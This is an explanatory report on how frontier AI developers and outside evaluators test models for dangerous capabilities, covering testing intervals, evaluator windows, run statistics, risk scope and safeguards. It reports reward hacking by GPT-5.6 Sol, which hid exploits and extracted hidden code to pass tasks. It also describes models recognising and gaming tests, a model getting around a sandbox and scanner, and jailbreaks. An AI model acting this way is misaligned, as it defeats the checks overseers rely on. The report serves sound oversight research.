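The right interval depends on how fast the dangerous capability is growing. If it doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/d)

If the capability doubles every four months, it grows to 1.7 times its starting level in three months and 2.8 times in six. The table also gives the growth for longer and shorter doubling times.

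| Time between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 3 months | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2.8× |
| 6 months | 1.7× | 2.8× | 8× |
| 12 months | 2.8× | 8× | 64× |

A model that passes a test, or its successor, may be more capable by the time of the next test. The developer therefore needs to act before a model reaches the dangerous level, with a margin at least as large as the possible growth in capability between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert ten hours, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. A developer that tests every six months should act once a model can complete tasks of about 3.5 hours, while one that tests every three months can wait until about six hours.

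This is the smallest margin that could work, because it assumes that new safeguards are ready on the day of the test result. If they take two months to build, a developer that tests every six months has to allow for eight months of growth, which is a factor of four, so it should act at 2.5 hours. It should add more margin for weak elicitation, since better scaffolding can reveal far more ability in the same model, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo.

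The formula only works for a quantity that can double, such as the length of a task. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly can't double its score, so the margin for that kind of test has to be based on how fast scores have risen in the past. Real progress is also less smooth than the formula implies, because a new model may bring a year's growth in one step. That is the best reason to have a compute or performance trigger as well as a date. Under Naver's rule, for example, steady growth with a four-month doubling time would take more than ten months to reach a factor of six, so the three-month date would nearly always come first and the sixfold trigger would matter only after a sudden jump.

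Few frameworks deal with this kind of margin. Stelling and colleagues also scored companies on how they account for improvements after training, including those that arrive after the evaluation. Full marks can require a stated safety margin, justified by forecasts of how quickly such improvements come. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest with 50%, and six companies scored zero.

Testing often enough would be harder if AI sped up AI research. Anthropic treats it as a threshold when the pace of progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automation. A capability that used to double every four months would then double every two. It would grow eightfold in six months instead of 2.8-fold, and a margin that had been adequate would be far too small. To keep its old margin, a developer would have to halve the interval between tests, while having more models to test and less time to think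 about each.

Astra gives some idea of how quickly an assessment can change. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model, which was still unreleased. OpenAI based this conclusion on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. The case doesn't show how fast Astra's abilities had grown, but it does show why a six-monthly review of released models can't be the main safeguard. OpenAI also acted before it had proof that the model had crossed the threshold, which its governance framework describes as a deliberate precaution. Acting early in this way gives companies a safety margin when they can't quantify one.

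### How long outside evaluators have had

The testing window is the time between an evaluator receiving a model and having to report. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen made only spot checks and corrections, so the list needs some caution. It quotes system cards and evaluators' reports for most entries, and miclchen advises readers to consult these for verified information. In the table, UK AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

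| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time as listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External testing groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About two and a half months before launch, inferred from dates |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
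| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
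| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Most of the windows since the start of 2025 lasted between one and three weeks. That range may not be typical of the industry, because many models had outside evaluations of undisclosed length. The entries also aren't fully comparable, because some give the time an evaluator had access and others give the time it spent working. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini would agree if OpenAI had counted working days.

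A testing window can be too short for the work, as Apollo Research found with Claude Opus 4.6. According to miclchen, Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than these dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. The system card's account of this decision is not evidence that the model is safe, but declining to give an opinion is more informative than a confident report based on tests the evaluator doesn't trust.

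### The dispute over OpenAI's testing times

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarised an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was giving evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless". Some researchers at OpenAI said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI said it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and testing "near final" models.

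The disclosed testing windows partly support the report. METR had seven days to test GPT-4.5 that February, but two to three weeks for o3 and o4-mini in the month of the report, so not every window was very short. The comparison with GPT-4 is harder to check. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before releasing the model, but the GPT-4 system card doesn't state how long each expert had access.

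OpenAI's reply is partly persuasive, because comparing only how long tests took ignores changes in method. If software can do overnight what used to take a team a month, a shorter testing period doesn't have to mean less testing. But automation helps least with the slowest work, such as inventing a test for a new ability or running a controlled trial in which people attempt a laboratory task over several weeks. Automation also doesn't address the complaint about biological risks, which was about how rigorously OpenAI tested as well as how long it took.

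### The 20-day standards

Two documents from 2025 recommend a longer window of at least 20 business days. The EU's code of practice, as quoted by miclchen, calls this appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, says it is "often necessary" for substantially novel systems, but doesn't apply the figure to modest updates of familiar models.

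The recommended 20 business days, or four weeks, is longer than almost any testing window in the table. The window for GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but shared preliminary results on 1 August, after 16 business days. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended time.

The 20-day figure is best seen as a rule of thumb. Neither wording ties it to a calculation of how many tests an evaluator has to run, and the time needed varies with the question. Checking whether a model can solve a fixed set of problems may take an afternoon, while four weeks may be too short for a trial with human participants.

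### What testers give up in a short window

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators with one to three weeks can use basic prompting, existing red-teaming methods and public benchmarks. This is often enough to find obvious vulnerabilities and get a rough idea of a model's abilities, but evaluators usually lack the time to design new evaluations, adapt old ones to the model, build special scaffolding or rerun tests that failed.

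This work matters most for a model that can do something new. Existing tests cover the dangers that evaluators already knew how to measure, and the scaffolding that suited the last model may not suit the next. When a model fails a test in a short window, the testers may not be able to tell whether it lacked the ability or their software broke. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect short windows to produce shallow elicitation and low confidence in the results. Testers can miss a danger, but a team without time to repeat a surprising result may also report one that isn't there.

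More staff can make up for some of the missing time. Ten people can write ten tests at once, but they can't fix a test until somebody has run it and seen how it fails. Charnock and colleagues assume that team size stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. If the evaluator has to divide its staff between three models, a longer window may add little.

Longer windows also take up more of the developer's staff time for supervision, and they worsen the problems of delayed releases and outdated checkpoints. A short window does much less harm if evaluators start with working tests. They can do part of this preparation beforehand if the developer tells them early what kind of model to expect and lets them build their software on an earlier model.

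The window also limits how many runs the testers can complete. If each run of a long task takes eight hours and the developer allows 50 runs at a time, the testers can finish 150 runs a day, provided nothing breaks. That comes to 450 runs in three days, 1,050 in a week and 4,200 in 20 business days (28 calendar days).

### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability *p* in each run, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances in another. The chance that a single run is clean is 1 − p. The chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

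P(at least one case in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in a 1,000-run evaluation is about 9.5% (1 − 0.9999^1,000), so about nine in ten such evaluations would miss it.

The same formula gives the number of runs that testers need. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, the chance of a completely clean result has to fall to 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The equation then simplifies to

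n ≈ 3/p

For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs.

If testers see no cases of misbehavior in *n* runs, they can rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce at least one case in more than 95% of such tests. This is known as the rule of three. With a thousand clean runs, testers can rule out rates above about 0.3%, but they can't distinguish a model that never misbehaves from one that misbehaves in 0.1% of runs.

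In ten million real runs, a behaviour with a rate of one in 10,000 will occur about 1,000 times. The last column of the table gives how many cases could still occur after a clean test.

| Clean test runs | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 behaviour would have appeared | Highest rate still plausible | Cases in ten million real runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
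| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 0.003% | 300 |

A developer would need 30 million clean test runs to show with the same confidence that the expected number of cases in ten million real runs is below one. That is three times as many runs as the use it was trying to predict. Simply repeating a test will not provide that assurance for a harm that is serious even if it happens once. The problem is worst for the long tasks that agents now do. At 150 runs a day, the 30,000 runs would take 200 days, so even a 20-day window would cover only a tenth of them.

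Testers may also need more than one case, because a single strange transcript can look like a software fault. For a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases, they need about 63,000 runs. A person or an automated monitor also has to recognise the behaviour. If a monitor detects only half of the cases, testers need twice as many runs. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, 30,000 runs will produce about 300 false alarms for people to read, with perhaps three real cases among them.

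Testers need fewer runs if they look where the behaviour is most likely, as red-teamers already do. If they find a type of situation in which it occurs once in 100 runs instead of once in 10,000, about 300 runs give them a 95% chance of seeing it. But the result no longer gives the rate in ordinary use unless they also know how often that type of situation comes up. This may be acceptable for a catastrophic behaviour, since learning that it can happen matters more than knowing exactly how often. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can also estimate a model's tendencies more accurately if they can see the probabilities behind its outputs, not just samples.

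### When the runs are not independent

The formulas assume that each run is an independent chance to see the behaviour. Repeating a few prompts many times breaks this assumption. Suppose a model misbehaves in only one situation in 1,000, and in only 10% of runs of that situation. Its overall rate is again one in 10,000. If testers run 10,000 different situations once each, they have a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour. If they instead run 100 situations 100 times each, they have only a 9.5% chance of including a situation that can trigger it, though if they do include one, they will almost certainly see the behaviour. Their 10,000 runs are about as likely to reveal it as 1,000 independent runs.

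A published number of runs can therefore be misleading if the report doesn't also give the number of distinct situations tested. Writing a realistic new situation takes much longer than rerunning an old one, so testers in a hurry are likely to end up with many runs but few situations.

Runs also affect one another when agents share files or can exchange messages. If one agent finds a way around a restriction and leaves the method where others can read it, cases will come in bursts. Most batches of runs may then have none while a few have hundreds, so a batch with no cases is weaker evidence than the rule of three implies. Testers would do better to count each whole group of agents as a single run.

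### When more time would not help

A short test can be enough to show that a model has an ability. If the model breaks into a well-defended system on the second day, the testers already know that it can. Time matters more when a developer wants to conclude that the model lacks an ability, because the developer then needs evidence that the testers tried hard enough to find it.

More runs don't help if the behaviour can't occur in the test. A model that recognises the test and behaves well in it could pass 30,000 runs as easily as 1,000, and the upper limit given by the rule of three would apply only to its rate of misbehaviour under test conditions. The testers would need a more realistic test instead, which may well take longer to build. More runs also won't reveal a hazard that depends on a tool the testers don't have or that falls outside their list of risks.

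## Deciding which risks, versions and uses are in scope

A developer sets the scope of an evaluation by choosing which categories of risk to test, how severe a harm must be to count, which version of the model and its safeguards to test, what tools and environment to give the model, and how to score the results. Each choice can cause the evaluation to miss a different kind of hazard.

### The categories of risk

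OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into tracked categories and research categories. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these capabilities before every deployment that the framework covers, and each category has High and Critical thresholds. The research categories include help with nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as models that act on their own over long periods, do badly in tests on purpose, copy themselves and resist shutdown, or undermine their safeguards. For these categories, OpenAI promises to study how the harm might come about, work on ways to measure it, and share summaries where feasible.

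OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable route from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the framework's definition of severe.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021.
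5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could undo it.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which deals with the company's legal duties, uses a different list, made up of four "systemic" risks: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The same four appear in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the EU's code of practice. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has one part for misuse and another for machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend).

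| Risk | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Listed | Listed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Listed, with research under way | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Listed, without defined tiers | Listed |
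| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Listed |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Mostly research categories | Listed, with mostly exploratory tiers | Listed |

Anthropic's policy also covers misalignment and automated research, since either can require the company to include an internal model in a risk report. OpenAI's column may change soon because of the rewrite Constantin reported, but the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version.

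A risk category can be much broader than the tests used to assess it. OpenAI's governance framework lists all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but the company builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and gives priority to biological tests. Under the Preparedness Framework, it also uses the biological results as indicators for chemical weapons. A model that is unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore look safer than it is.

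The reasons for leaving something out also matter. In its template, METR excludes radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because AI can't overcome the difficulty of getting the material. OpenAI also mentions the physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon, but adds that much of the necessary information is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. METR's reasons are judgements about the size of the risk, whereas classification prevents a company from testing for the risk properly and isn't evidence of how large it is.

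### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk categories in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported the change under a headline about mass manipulation.

OpenAI gave two reasons. It believes many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and it concluded that these risks don't fit the framework's criteria. It didn't say which criterion they fail. Severity seems most likely, because OpenAI refers to its definition of severe harm in the same sentence, but propaganda could also fail the fifth criterion if it works slowly enough for people to respond.

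When OpenAI announced the new version, it said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. But the new version no longer requires OpenAI to measure persuasion before a release and act if it crosses a threshold.

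Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. DeepMind uses "critical capability level" to mean a threshold at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protections. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new level concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts. DeepMind's stated reason, quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, is that the addition puts into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people.

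Google DeepMind (2026) describes a trial that tests AI manipulation on human participants. Researchers first measure each participant's attitude on a subject, then randomly assign participants to a baseline without AI or to one of two AI conditions, which differ in whether the steering of the model is explicit. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again, test whether behaviour has changed, and debrief the participants. The research covers both efficacy (how well manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model uses it).

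The two companies' approaches to manipulation are closer than their lists of risks suggest. DeepMind calls its manipulation level "exploratory". OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 lists harmful manipulation again, and OpenAI also calls its approach exploratory. They disagree mainly about timing, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is probably a better way to deal with many of these risks than testing a model beforehand.

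OpenAI has a point about influence operations. They depend on fake accounts, an audience and a steady supply of posts, which a test of the model alone can't reproduce. A developer may be able to spot a campaign in its usage data, but this monitoring starts only after the harm has begun, and it can't cover a model whose weights somebody has stolen. It is also a poor way to learn whether the model changed anyone's mind. A trial like DeepMind's can measure that directly, although volunteers who get a debriefing are in a very different position from voters who talk to a chatbot for months. Doing both would give the best evidence, but only the trial can inform a decision to release the model.

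### How severe a harm has to be

Two frameworks can list the same risk category but cover different events. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's governance framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion of damage would meet the governance framework's damage threshold but fall short of the Preparedness Framework's economic threshold by a factor of ten or more.

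A limit for single incidents can also leave out harm that is spread across many small ones. If criminals used a model to run 100,000 scams that each took $20,000, the victims would lose $2 billion in total, but no single scam would come close to the limit.

The capability thresholds narrow the scope further by specifying who gets the help. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Its Critical threshold concerns a model that enables experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or that can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat by itself. Read strictly, neither threshold covers a model that makes trained biologists much faster at producing a known pathogen. Such a model would often help novices too, so the gap may rarely matter, but a test with only novice participants would miss a model that helped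 only the trained biologists.

OpenAI also had to choose what to compare the model with. For biology, its High threshold is based on how much more a model helps than the tools available in 2021, which is a stricter test than comparing it with today's chatbots. If developers used current AI as the baseline, each new model could look harmless because it was only slightly more helpful than the last. The framework does let OpenAI relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI has to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

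### Testing with and without safeguards

Suppose a model without safeguards succeeds at 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its released version refuses 95% of the requests. When tested, the released version would succeed at 3% of the tasks. A much weaker model that never refuses could get the same score. The two would look equally safe, but a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusals, could raise the first model's success rate to 60%, while the second's would stay at 3%.

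Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish results from tests both with and without safeguards. A test without safeguards estimates the harm from someone who has got around all the protections by jailbreaking the model, training it further or stealing its weights. A test with safeguards estimates the harm from someone who has to use the model as released. Each test gives only a lower bound on the harm, and attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks.

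The two results can combine in four ways.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe to release, even with public weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | May be safe now, but a more capable successor needs better safeguards |
| Dangerous | Refuses dangerous requests | May be safe through a restricted interface, if the developer protects the weights and prevents users from training the refusals away |
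| Dangerous | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any deployment |

They tried this on four models from 2024. Since they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o turn these questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

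OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o were similarly capable, with 70–75% accuracy, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with 10–15%. If 60% accuracy is unacceptably high, o1 might be safe to offer through an interface if its weights are well protected, while GPT-4o would need better safeguards first. Capability scores alone would not have shown this difference. If the limit is 80%, all four models might be fit for release, so the choice of threshold can matter as much as the measurement.

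Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, and it is best read that way. Multiple-choice chemistry is a crude measure of the ability to make a weapon, and with 39 requests the difference between 10% and 15% is about two answers.

Some may object that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model can't do anything dangerous without safeguards, there is no need to measure how often it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable successor. This is a good reason to run the test, but a weaker reason to delay a harmless model. The case for testing both with and without safeguards is much stronger when a model is dangerous, because the developer needs to know how much safety depends on the safeguards.

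Another objection is that testing may require creating a version of the model that never refuses, which thieves would want. Some developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so they may not already have such a version. Bowen and colleagues think strict access rules can handle this security risk.

A survey of disclosures up to early 2025 found that Google had reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, while Anthropic had reported such tests only on a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models. OpenAI had reported both kinds of test for o1. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to indicate risk levels before and after mitigation. It keeps this distinction in version 2 of the framework, but now runs capability tests on a model with negligible refusals and assesses the safeguards in a separate report.

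The label on a tested version also needs checking. Bowen and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't specify how often a "low-refusal" model refuses, and that Meta's cybersecurity tests "without guardrails" used models that still refused some requests. Each refusal in such a test counts as a failure, so the model seems less capable than it is.

### Which models a conclusion covers

Even a careful conclusion about one model may not apply to the next. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that misaligned actions Claude Opus 4 took on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It found that this conclusion also held for Claude Opus 4.1, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

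The report focuses on evidence up to 20 August 2025, and Anthropic finalised it on 26 October. By then the company had published system cards for both excluded models, so the report did not cover all of Anthropic's current models.

Anthropic had good reason to draw the line there. Its argument rests partly on the claims that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it can't reliably hide its reasoning or actions in such tasks, and that it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to another. Any of these claims may be weaker for a newer model. Anthropic expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of its alignment tests, and it saw warning signs in how Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 recognised evaluations.

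The report also excludes harm in which people's malicious actions play a central part, and lesser forms of misalignment such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). "Very low risk" therefore refers only to sabotage by two particular models, not to the risk of someone using Opus 4 to plan an attack.

An explicit statement of which models a safety argument covers is more useful than a general statement that a company's models are safe. It also creates a duty to produce a new argument for each model left out.

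### The tools and surroundings

A model's abilities depend on the tools and systems it can use. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, it was judging what the model could do with the right tools and access. Testing the same model in a plain chat window, where it couldn't run software or probe systems, could have produced a very different result.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests with the most capable settings and the best scaffolding available. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the tests should also account for further training that attackers could do. An unchanged model can come back into scope, for example when OpenAI first lets customers fine-tune it or adds a significant new feature. Smaller models that OpenAI derives from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant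 jump in capability.

OpenAI's two frameworks treat internal use differently. The Preparedness Framework covers significant agents that only employees use, if those agents substantially advance what AI can do. The governance framework's processes apply to released models and, in some cases, to internal ones. For internal models, they cover only risks that arise when a model gets around oversight, so they would not cover an employee's use of an unreleased model to plan a biological attack.

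The Preparedness Framework also leaves part of this gap open. A model that reaches the High capability level in biology needs security controls during development, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. OpenAI asks for protection against malicious insiders at the Critical level. At High, even a sound test of the public version's misuse safeguards could reveal little about what a rogue employee could do. That risk was one of METR's reasons for wanting tests before internal use.

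### What counts as success

METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can change a result. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On a set of software tasks, METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

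METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how scorers treat such runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
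|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows why the figures diverge so much. Suppose a model attempts 16-hour tasks ten times. It succeeds honestly in three runs, fails in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its time horizon is below 16 hours. If the scorers drop the cheating runs, it succeeds in three of six, or 50%, so its time horizon is exactly 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the time horizon is above 16 hours, perhaps beyond the longest task in the set.

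GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon is at least 24 times as long under one scoring rule as under another. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals at least a year and a half of progress.

Each rule also measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as intended, but it may understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets the desired result by any means. That can be more useful to someone worried about hacking, since extracting hidden code takes skill, but it greatly exaggerates the model's ability to do long software projects. Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

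METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The cheating rate, and therefore the score, may depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. METR still concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This reasoning is reasonable, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which is when an independent measurement would matter most.

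METR had focused its testing on capability, but the same runs also provided evidence about the model's behaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. It would be more worried if a future model showed far less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A report that gave only the time horizon under the standard rule would reflect this behaviour only as a somewhat lower score.

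### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer also has to interpret its own scope. In early 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, which OpenAI did as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. The group argued that the High rating required special safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of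 actions without human direction. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model.

The dispute wasn't about protections against misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

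The disputed passage is a table in the Preparedness Framework. The safeguards column for High cyber capability lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the neighbouring risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with both capabilities could get past its sandboxes and monitoring.

OpenAI's reading fits the requirement's purpose. If the danger arises only when a model has both capabilities, a model with only one doesn't need the protection. The Midas Project's reading fits the layout more closely, since the requirement itself states no condition. An outside analysis, **OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework**, also describes cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

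Another part of the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. Under long-range autonomy, the framework already suggests a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High in any tracked category. If the cyber requirement also depended on autonomy, it would largely repeat this suggestion, and there would be little reason to put it in the cyber row alone. OpenAI could answer that the report is only a "potential response" under long-range autonomy, but a requirement in the cyber row. The text doesn't settle the matter, though on balance it seems to support the Midas Project's reading slightly more.

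OpenAI's reading also makes the requirement depend on long-range autonomy, one of the framework's research categories, which had no published threshold that outsiders could use to tell whether the requirement applied. OpenAI released the clarification with the model, when the company had an interest in the narrower meaning.

OpenAI rated the model High before it had proof, as a cautious developer should. But if a precautionary rating exposes a company to legal claims, the next company may wait for proof. Clearer wording before a release would avoid the problem without discouraging caution.

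### How narrow the scope should be

The best argument for a narrow scope is that testers have limited time and should spend it on the most severe risks. OpenAI sets a high bar for including a risk so that the worst ones get attention in proportion to their severity. A team with 60 working days before a release can spend 20 on each of three risks or five on each of twelve. Five days may not be enough to fix a broken test, let alone find a rare behaviour.

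Being unable to measure a risk is also a good reason to leave it out of scope. A threshold for a risk nobody can measure will either never apply or apply by guesswork. A bad test can also do more harm than no test, because a clean result may reassure readers who would have stayed wary if the developer had said it hadn't tested for the risk.

A risk can be hard to measure and still be very dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI classified long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research categories, partly because its account of the risks from autonomy wasn't mature enough. In 2026 its long-horizon model got around both a sandbox and a scanner. Nobody can know whether formal thresholds would have led OpenAI to find the problem earlier, but it appeared in an area the company had judged unready for its strictest testing.

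Evaluating risks in separate categories can also miss dangers that combine several abilities. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it, so a persuasive model could make cyberattacks more dangerous, even though OpenAI no longer treats persuasion as a separate category. A high bar for severity also excludes harms that are small for each person but affect many people, such as GPT-4o's excessive flattery in 2025. A company that sets the scope of its own evaluations also saves time and avoids awkward findings by keeping that scope narrow.

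These objections apply more strongly to ignoring a risk entirely than to reserving the most expensive tests for a few risks. METR's template combines a broad review with closer analysis of selected risks. The developer first reviews a wide range of possible harms, including concentration of power and threats to freedom of expression. It always analyses the four main risks and adds others according to criteria such as how fast a harm spreads and whether anyone can remedy it. The model card explains why each risk was included or excluded. The developer also runs open-ended tests for behaviour that nobody predicted.

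A brief review would answer most of the argument about limited staff, because it takes far less staff time than a laboratory trial. It wouldn't solve the measurement problem, because open-ended testing has no pass mark. Such testing can reveal a hazard missing from the list, but finding nothing new doesn't show that the list is complete.

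## Giving outside evaluators access

Outside evaluators may think of dangers that a developer left off its list, but how well they can test for them before release depends on the terms they get. Five terms matter most:

- Model access: whether evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, or can also train the model further and look inside it.
- Information: what the developer tells them about the training data, its own tests and its safeguards.
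- Questions: who decides what they investigate.
- Timing: when an assessment happens, and who can start one.
- Publication: what they can tell the public without the developer's consent.

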